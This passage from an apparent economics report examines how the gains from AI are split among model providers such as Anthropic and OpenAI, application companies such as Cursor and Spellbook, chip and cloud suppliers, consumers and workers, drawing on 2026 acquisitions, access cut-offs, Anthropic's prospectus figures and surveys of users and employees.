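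Training a model also takes a great deal of computing power, and in 2026 SpaceX, which had it, bought Cursor. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. It obtained an option to buy Cursor in April and exercised the option in June, two trading days after its own stock-market debut. By then the two companies were already training Composer together on xAI's Colossus supercomputer, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026).

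SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, entirely in SpaceX shares. Estimates of Cursor's annual revenue rate differ, and so do the multiples based on them. PitchBook (2026) put the price at 30 times a rate of $2 billion. IDC estimated the rate at about $2.6 billion in June, which makes the price 23 times revenue. Digital Applied's *SpaceX Buys Cursor for $60B* (2026) used about $4 billion, or 15 times, and described Cursor as caught in a "margin trap". Revenue doesn't show how much Cursor kept after paying for models, so the price is mainly evidence of what Cursor's customers, staff and software were worth to a company that needed them.

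Anthropic has pointed to Cursor as evidence that it isn't destroying its customers. Semafor quotes an Anthropic employee, Mohiuddin, as saying, "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor". Cursor's founders and investors did well, but Cursor became part of a company that makes its own models, which is not a realistic option for most of Anthropic's customers.

OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor with models after SpaceX bought the company. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day of the contract and said that Cursor would get none of its future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. It said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

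Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, according to the news site The State of AI. Losing Anthropic's models would presumably hurt Cursor much more. But SpaceX supplies computing to Anthropic, so each company has something the other needs.

### When a provider withdraws access

In mid-2025 Anthropic stopped supplying Claude to Windsurf, a coding company and rival of Cursor, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". In August 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI, saying it had used Claude to test GPT-5 before the model's launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which was using Claude through Cursor.

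All these cases, including OpenAI's decision on Cursor, involved a company that made rival models or was expected to join a company that did. None shows a provider cutting off an independent application company simply because its product was too successful. Anthropic's terms would allow that, though, because they forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service", which Brookings reads as covering a coding or legal application as well as a rival model. Google's and OpenAI's comparable rules cover only competing models.

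The threat can cost a start-up money even if no provider ever carries it out. Suppose a founder could sell her company for $10 million to an ordinary software firm or $14 million to a company that makes models. If half the product's value depends on a supplier that would cut off access after a sale to the model maker, the company may be worth only $7 million to that buyer, unless the buyer's own model can do the same work. The software firm would then be the only serious bidder.

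### Jasper and Spellbook

A provider can also undercut a customer without meaning to. Jasper sold a writing assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, and in October 2022 it raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Its early customers had paid mostly for a convenient way to get text out of a model. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which offered that to anyone for free. Jasper cut staff in July 2023 and concentrated on selling to companies' marketing departments.

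Spellbook launched a few months before ChatGPT and also ran on other companies' models. Its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, told Asplund in *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts* that ChatGPT's release frightened the company at first, but that it then had more enquiries than ever because ChatGPT had shown lawyers what AI could do.

Anthropic entered Spellbook's market on 2 February 2026 with a legal add-on for Claude. Shares in legal publishers plunged, and RELX, the owner of LexisNexis, had its steepest one-day fall since 1988, according to *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI (2026 Guide)* (Pajkovic, 2026). Spellbook again gained customers, growing from about 4,000 when Stevenson gave the interview to 5,000 by the time of Anthropic's case study. He said that lawyers booked about 200 demonstrations a week in December and 450 a week after the headlines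 about Claude, though a booked demonstration isn't a sale and the head of a company has reason to sound confident about a new competitor.

Stevenson thinks companies that offer little more than a chat box are in trouble. Spellbook works inside Microsoft Word, where lawyers already write their contracts. One feature compares a contract, such as a New York commercial lease, with the market norm, using data that Anthropic doesn't have. Its engineers also work hard to preserve a document's formatting, because lawyers stop using products that disturb it. Early on, the company tried to improve its own model but gave up. In the summer of 2026, Spellbook ran mostly on Claude, with about 15 different set-ups for reviewing contracts alone, and its engineers used Claude Code.

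Part of that advantage has since shrunk. *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI* (Pajkovic, 2026) reports that by November Claude could edit Word documents with tracked changes, and that a subscription cost a fraction of what specialist legal AI did. The article is on Spellbook's own website, so what it says in Claude's favor is more credible than its list of what Claude still lacks, which includes market data.

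Moving to another supplier wouldn't free Spellbook from competition. On 17 September, OpenAI offered law firms a version of its best model set up for legal work, and also invited legal software companies to build on it (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Microsoft, whose Word program Spellbook depends on, followed in October with contract review and drafting in Copilot. In *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (2026), Ambrogi counts Microsoft as the fourth AI giant to enter law in five months.

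Spellbook can still use the rivalry between suppliers to get a better price or model, but it can't easily find a leading supplier with no interest in contract work. The same may happen in other trades. Anthropic released tools for several industries in the first half of 2026, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described them as a threat to firms that build on its models. In October Anthropic said it might compete with application start-ups "from time to time" in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

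### Large and small customers

Cursor and Spellbook had money, engineers and enough business to make switching worthwhile. Suppose a cheaper model saved Spellbook ten cents on each of its 530,000 monthly reviews, and adapting and testing its software cost $200,000. Spellbook would save $53,000 a month and recover the $200,000 in less than four months. A lawyer working alone who reviews 40 contracts a month would save $4 a month. If she spent five hours testing the cheaper model, at $100 an hour, she would need more than ten years to recover the $500.

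Larger customers also have more bargaining power. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would take a threat to leave from any of them seriously. The figures work out to about $230 a year for each of its 40 million or so smaller customers. A smaller customer can leave at any time but spends too little to negotiate.

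The lawyer has some advantages over a company like Spellbook. She pays by the month, she has no software to rebuild, and no provider would bother to cut her off for competing with it. If Claude for contract review gets better, she can cancel her specialist tool and save money. She benefits from the competition that threatens Spellbook, at least until her clients start using the same products.

A sole trader who sells software is in a weaker position than either. She depends on a supplier as Spellbook does, but she can't train a model, and if she spends a few weeks adapting to a new one, she can't do any other work in that time. Shlomo got Base44 out of this position by selling it to Wix, which could pay for a model. Most founders will have to keep their product simple enough to move to another provider, which means storing prompts, tests and customers' records outside any one provider's system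 and checking now and then that a second model can do the job.

Users of tools such as Cursor face a similar problem. According to *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026), a programmer can keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering a personal account key and paying OpenAI directly. But several of Cursor's most convenient features run only on models that Cursor supplies, so a personal key doesn't restore everything.

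Switching could also become harder for everyone. The OECD warns that as agents are integrated more deeply into companies' computer systems, security concerns could raise the cost of changing supplier and push buyers towards large firms that sell AI and security together. A bank that had spent six months approving one provider's agents would be unlikely to replace them just because a rival was 20 per cent cheaper.

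### The proposed ban on unjust discrimination

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) propose a legal ban on unjust discrimination by model providers, in price, speed or quality of service, against companies that build on their models. Providers could still sell their own applications, but they could not cut off a customer for competing with them, slow down its service while speeding up their own, or use its data to build a copy of its product.

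Wheeler, a former chairman of America's communications regulator, and Ramzanali compare models to railways, telegraphs and telephones, which had to serve competitors on equal terms. They also cite internet providers that slowed rival video services. Nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 group at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, built their businesses around AI, and nearly all relied on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

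The best argument against a new law is that a customer cut off by one provider may be able to switch to another. Brookings noted in March that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models of similar coding ability, so a company that lost access to one could use another or a cheap Chinese open-weight model. Brookings still supported a rule, because all three companies could enforce their exclusions at once as they moved into the same markets. The Chinese models are the main protection against that, but a government could restrict them for reasons unrelated to competition.

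Regulators would also find it hard to decide which discrimination is unjust. A ban would probably have covered Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf, since Anthropic's stated reason was that Windsurf's likely new owner was a rival. OpenAI's case against Cursor is less clear because it rests on broken contracts. A provider also discriminates when it keeps a dangerous model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and a regulator would have to judge whether the danger was real. Slow service may be caused by a shortage of computing capacity rather than discrimination.

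Equal token prices might not help Cursor much, even if a regulator could enforce them. In the earlier example, Anthropic could charge Claude Code the same $100 for tokens that it charges Cursor and still sell the subscription for $60. Claude Code would show a loss of $40 and the model business a profit of $70, so Anthropic would still make $30. To stop this, the rule would have to forbid providers from selling their applications for less than a rival would pay for the tokens. Programmers would then pay more, at least at first.

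Small customers would gain less than start-ups from a non-discrimination rule. The version that Brookings supports bans unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers. Someone who spends $230 a year is not in the same situation as someone who spends $2 million, so a provider could still give large buyers volume discounts. The rule would help a sole trader mainly by keeping independent tools on the market for her to buy.

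No such rule looks close to becoming law in the United States. Brookings expects little from existing antitrust law because, under a Supreme Court decision, even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. It thinks a new statute would be necessary, similar to a 2022 bill on online platforms, but considers that unlikely in the current political climate. Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest that state legislatures could act as well as Congress.

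The EU's Digital Markets Act already bans some of this conduct by the largest online platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI services, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler. The OECD advises competition authorities to watch the market in real time, make it easier for different systems to work together, and examine acquisitions and partnerships that could lock customers in. It warns that acting early could hold back innovation, while waiting could let a few companies become too well established to challenge.

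## Where the money has gone so far

If model providers are taking the gain from cheap AI, it should eventually appear in their accounts. Until autumn 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on leaks and estimates. Then Anthropic had to disclose its finances because it was about to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the American stock-market regulator on 26 October, with results to the end of June, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on 2 November.

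### Anthropic's revenue dollar

The table shows where each dollar of revenue went in 2026, using the figures Sacra took from the filing. The first-quarter costs are the nine-month totals minus the costs of the later quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure, per dollar of revenue | Other operating costs, per dollar | Operating result, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | 72 cents | 64 cents | 35-cent loss |
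| April to June | $11.6 billion | 48 cents | 43 cents | 8-cent profit |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 58 cents | 45 cents | 3-cent loss |
| Nine months | $33.2 billion | 57 cents | 47 cents | 4-cent loss |

After a spring quarter that looked like the start of a very profitable business, Anthropic's growth slowed from 144 per cent a quarter to 47 per cent, and it had to rent $5 billion of computing at short notice, about half of all it used that summer. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. Anthropic didn't publish the difference. If the same computing would have cost $3.5 billion under long contracts, those contracts would have turned the quarter's $567 million loss into a profit of about $930 million. In that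 case, the owners of spare computers collected an extra $1.5 billion because computers were scarce.

A good part of Anthropic's other costs goes to its staff. Over the nine months, the company made an operating loss of $1.3 billion but an adjusted profit of $4.1 billion, according to Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment. The $5.4 billion difference, equal to 16% of revenue, consists of share-based pay, non-cash donations and legal settlements. About $2 billion of it was a charge for matching employees' gifts to charity.

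There are no accounts yet for any period after September, but Anthropic has published a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. It multiplies usage fees from the last 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Four times the third quarter's revenue is only about $68 billion. Most of the gap comes from growth, but one busy month can also push up a run rate, and Anthropic warns that its growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

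### Why 57 cents is not a gross margin

The 57 cents pays for training new models and other research as well as answering customers' requests. Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't establish a gross margin, so the figure doesn't show that Anthropic's is 43 per cent.

Sacra's figures don't include the split between training and serving customers, and the answer changes a lot with it.

| Share of computing that goes on training and research | Cost of serving customers, per dollar of revenue | Margin after that cost |
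|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42 cents | 58% |
| 50% | 28 cents | 72% |
| 75% | 14 cents | 86% |

The middle row is close to SemiAnalysis's May estimate of more than 70 per cent. A true gross margin would be a little lower than any of these figures, because it would also subtract costs such as customer support.

For a freelancer deciding how far to rely on cheap AI, a 72 per cent margin means that a price war could push Anthropic's prices much lower before the company lost money on each request. But it also means that Anthropic already charges several times what a request costs to serve, which it couldn't do without pricing power.

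But Anthropic can't treat training as a one-off expense. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that models released in the six months before September brought in over 80 per cent of third-quarter revenue. If the company stopped training, most of its income would be at risk within a year. Garicano and Saa-Requejo predicted something like this, saying the labs would spend their profits on the next model.

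The trend gives their argument less support. In early 2025 Anthropic took in about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training. By the spring of 2026 it took in $2.08 on the same basis. The figure fell to $1.72 in the summer, when rivals were cutting prices. One weaker quarter isn't enough to tell whether the spring or the summer was the exception.

### Two payments to the cloud companies

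Many businesses buy Claude through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where it appears on the same bill as their other computing. These marketplaces brought in 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon and Google in 2025 and paid them $351 million in commission, or 16 cents per dollar, according to 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, which draws on a Reuters report. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that the cloud companies earn money twice, because Anthropic also rents computers from them. On a $100 sale, if Anthropic spent its usual $57 on computing and rented it all from the company that made the sale, that company would receive $73, including its $16 commission.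 It would still have to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that money.

The commission also affects the figure of 57 cents of each dollar spent on computing. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the $16 as a marketing cost. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that accounting rules require it because Anthropic sets the price and delivers the service. If the 2025 commission and the 48 per cent share held for all of the first nine months of 2026, the fees would be about $2.6 billion. Subtracting them would reduce revenue to $30.7 billion and raise computing's share to 61 cents of each dollar, but the operating loss would stay the same.

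The marketplaces bring Anthropic customers it might not reach alone. But the cloud companies that run them can see Anthropic's prices and terms, sell competing models and decide which products their sales staff promote. Freelancers on Upwork are in a similar position, although Anthropic has far more bargaining power.

### $900.9 billion of commitments

Anthropic has promised to spend about $900.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to its final prospectus, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

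The amendment earlier in November had put the total at $895.4 billion, with about $447.5 billion due before 2031, or $105 billion a year if spread evenly. If Anthropic kept spending 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, it would need revenue of about $185 billion a year to cover that, nearly three times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Google's cloud accounts for about $121.3 billion of the total, and Amazon's for at least $110 billion through April 2036. Payments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion by 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Yicai also reports that about $213.8 billion of the total either depends on conditions, such as a partner finding finance or finishing a building, or comes from arrangements that Anthropic can leave before they take effect.

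Customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has committed to spend on computing. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in signed contracts it had not yet delivered on, and many large customers pay by use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company with long-term bills and customers who can leave. It did have $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

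This mismatch could benefit small users. Suppose Anthropic has booked capacity for 100 million requests a month, must pay for it even if it goes unused, and sells only 60 million at ten cents each. Serving another request on an idle machine costs almost nothing extra, so selling the other 40 million at two cents would earn more than leaving the machines idle. Telecommunications companies with too much fibre faced the same choice around 2000. If demand instead exceeds capacity, the owners of computers can raise their prices, as they did in the summer.

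### Who pays Anthropic

Over the year to September, the roughly 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 brought in $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. More than 1,900 of them spent over $1 million, and about 250 spent over $10 million. The smaller customers spent about $230 each on average, so an average large customer brought in as much revenue as about 9,600 small ones.

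Small users paid roughly $9 billion in a year, though they can look unimportant in the filing. The filing also counts some small users' spending under large customers, because programmers working alone pay application companies like Cursor, which then pay Anthropic. The 40 million or so smaller customers include students and people planning holidays, who buy the same $20 plan as small firms.

What users gain from an average payment of $230 depends on how much time they save. Someone who saves one hour a month, at $50 an hour, gains $600 a year and pays Anthropic 38 per cent of it. Someone who saves five hours a month pays less than 8 per cent, and someone who rarely opens the program has wasted $230. Anthropic's accounts look the same in all three cases, but they show that the company isn't collecting much from the average small user. If small users aren't better off, the likelier reasons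 are falling prices for their work or the cost of finding customers.

Large firms aren't paying much relative to their expenses either. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and that these payments were less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses in the third quarter. If Claude cut such a company's costs by 1 per cent, the company would save more than ten times what it paid. Few firms can show such savings yet, judging by Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives.

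### OpenAI, Nvidia and the application companies

OpenAI lost far more than Anthropic. Its revenue rose nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its adjusted operating loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. That loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay. Including it, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

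OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue shrank from $1.50 to $1.09 on the adjusted figures, and businesses now bring in more than half of its revenue. Investors have had reason to be wary, though. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave its annualised revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

For now, OpenAI's investors pay for part of what its users get, as Polsia's did on a small scale. This benefits users while it lasts, but it doesn't count as value that OpenAI has captured.

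Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to October and kept about $87 billion of it after the cost of what it sold. That gross profit was more than three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, which was $27 billion in the quarter that ended a month earlier.

That comparison overstates how much of today's AI spending Nvidia captures. A cloud company that buys a chip in October may use it for years, and may use it for its own search engine or advertising. Nvidia also has to pay for research, staff and tax out of the $87 billion. Even so, Nvidia has already earned its profit, while most of the labs' profit is still a forecast. The cloud companies are growing quickly too. Ehsan reports that Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39 per cent in the third quarter, to $46 billion, and that Google's cloud grew by 103 per cent.

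Some of this growth may come from suppliers investing in their own customers. If a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends that money on the company's computers, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, though nobody outside the pair has bought anything yet. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other suppliers of chips or computing agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public sale. Ehsan notes that it is hard to tell how much of the demand for cloud computing would exist without such investments.

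Application companies are mostly private and publish much less. The available figures for gross margin range from below zero at Polsia to the roughly 60 per cent that Wix forecast for Base44. Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market, according to a November Forbes report cited by Sacra. This is an example of an application company using its ability to switch providers, but it doesn't show whether Spellbook's profits rose.

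### Shareholders' gains

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the value of notes and similar agreements with investors, which had almost nothing to do with running the business. Investors had given Anthropic money in return for a right to shares later. As the shares became more valuable, so did what Anthropic owed, and accounting rules made it record the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the notes had in effect already turned into shares.

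Investors in Anthropic recorded a gain corresponding to that entry. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its Anthropic stake. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in its IPO, and they opened on 19 November at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion.

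These gains are much larger than any operating profit in the AI model business, but they depend on what investors expect. To earn 5 per cent a year on a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need annual profits of $100 billion. At the third quarter's adjusted margin of 15 per cent, that would require about $670 billion in annual revenue, roughly ten times its recent pace. People who bought at that valuation are betting that providers will take a large part of the gain from AI. Early shareholders who sell at that price keep the money even if the bet fails.

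### What consumers would want for giving AI up

Users' gains don't appear in anybody's accounts, so economists have to ask about them. In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford gave Americans a choice between keeping generative AI tools for a month and giving them up for varying sums of money. On average, people wanted $98 to give them up. Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied this by 82 million users and twelve months to get about $97 billion for 2024, which they compared with roughly $7 billion of revenue for the leading providers.

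On those figures, users got about $14 of benefit, beyond what they paid, for every dollar the providers took in. Like Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent, this suggests that most of the gain goes to users. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a newer estimate of the benefit to users, $172 billion a year by early 2026, and reports that the value to the median user tripled in a year.

Such numbers are best treated as rough, partly because people usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The average can also be far from what a typical user would ask for. If five users ask for $5, $10, $15, $60 and $400, the average is $98 but the median is $15.

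The choice also involves losing all generative AI tools at once. A user who would need $98 to give up all of them might accept $2 to give up only ChatGPT, since she could use Claude or Gemini instead. She gains $98 from the industry as a whole, but the amount OpenAI could add to her bill is closer to $2.

When freelancers say how much money they would want to go a month without AI, their answers cover both private and work use. A writer might want $500 because she would lose all her orders to writers who still had AI. That amount reflects what she would lose to competitors. It isn't a net gain to her trade, since everyone's prices have already fallen. The method also doesn't subtract losses such as those of an illustrator whose customers stop calling, and it leaves out people who never use AI but pay less for a product page because someone else used it.

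### Workers and owners inside firms

When an employee uses AI to finish her work sooner, the gain can go to her as higher pay or shorter hours, to her employer as profit, or to customers as lower prices. Denmark is a good place to look for gains in pay and hours, because the state records both for almost everyone.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked records of pay and hours to surveys of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The surveys covered eleven occupations in which chatbots ought to help, including teachers, accountants, journalists and software developers. They compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after ChatGPT came out, and found no significant effect on either in any of the occupations. They could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

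Chatbot users said they saved 2.8 per cent of their working time, which is about an hour in a Danish week of 37 hours. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3 to 7 per cent of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay. For an employee who earns $50,000 a year, a 2.8 per cent gain is worth $1,400, of which she would receive $42 to $98. That is less than half the $240 annual price of a $20-a-month subscription. Some of the saved time also went on new work. About 8 per cent of workers had new tasks because of chatbots, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

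The study ends in 2024, before agents could carry out long jobs on their own. Workers reported the time savings themselves. Danish pay agreements also run for years, so a gain might take a while to reach wages. It is still the best evidence on employees from that period, because it links a large survey to official pay records, which gave workers little opportunity to exaggerate what they earn.

The records don't show who got the rest of the gain. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European and American firms by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity in EU firms by 4 per cent without reducing employment, with the largest gains in medium-sized and large firms. For a company that produces $100,000 of value per worker, a 4 per cent gain is $4,000 per worker. If pay stays the same, the owners get all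 of it, minus the cost of the AI and the training. If competitors make the same gain, some of it will go to customers.

A self-employed writer gets the whole saving from AI as soon as she starts using it, without waiting for a pay round as an employee would. She also bears the whole loss when the price per page falls, whereas an employee is protected for a time by a salary.

### The sizes side by side

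| Who | What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| American consumers | Estimated benefit beyond what they pay | $172 billion a year |
| Nvidia | Gross profit, quarter to October 2026 | About $87 billion |
| Amazon | Paper gain, mostly on its Anthropic stake, second quarter of 2026 | $53.4 billion |
| Anthropic | Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion loss |
| OpenAI | Operating result including pay in shares, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion loss |
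| Danish employees in exposed jobs | Change in earnings by 2024 | Less than 1 per cent either way |

These figures can't be added up to get shares of one total. A survey answer about giving up a chatbot measures something different from a chip maker's profit, and Amazon's gain is partly a forecast of profits that Anthropic hasn't made. Still, the differences in size are too large to come from differences in method alone. Consumers and chip suppliers have already gained a great deal. The labs have so far passed on more than they have earned, and employees' pay had hardly moved by 2024.

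The largest gap in the evidence is how much businesses gain from AI. They pay for most of the AI the labs sell, but no survey has measured their surplus the way Collis and Brynjolfsson measured consumers'. Outsiders can also only estimate the labs' margin on a single request, because they can't see how much of the labs' computing serves current customers and how much goes into developing later models.

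Savings from lower prices are even harder to measure. If the price of a product page falls from $50 to $30 because writers use AI, each shop saves $20 a page. The writers record lower revenue and the model provider records a few cents in fees, but the $20 appears only as a lower expense for the shop. To measure such savings, someone would have to track the price of work of the same quality from year to year, for product pages, logos, contracts, bookkeeping and everything else that has become cheaper.
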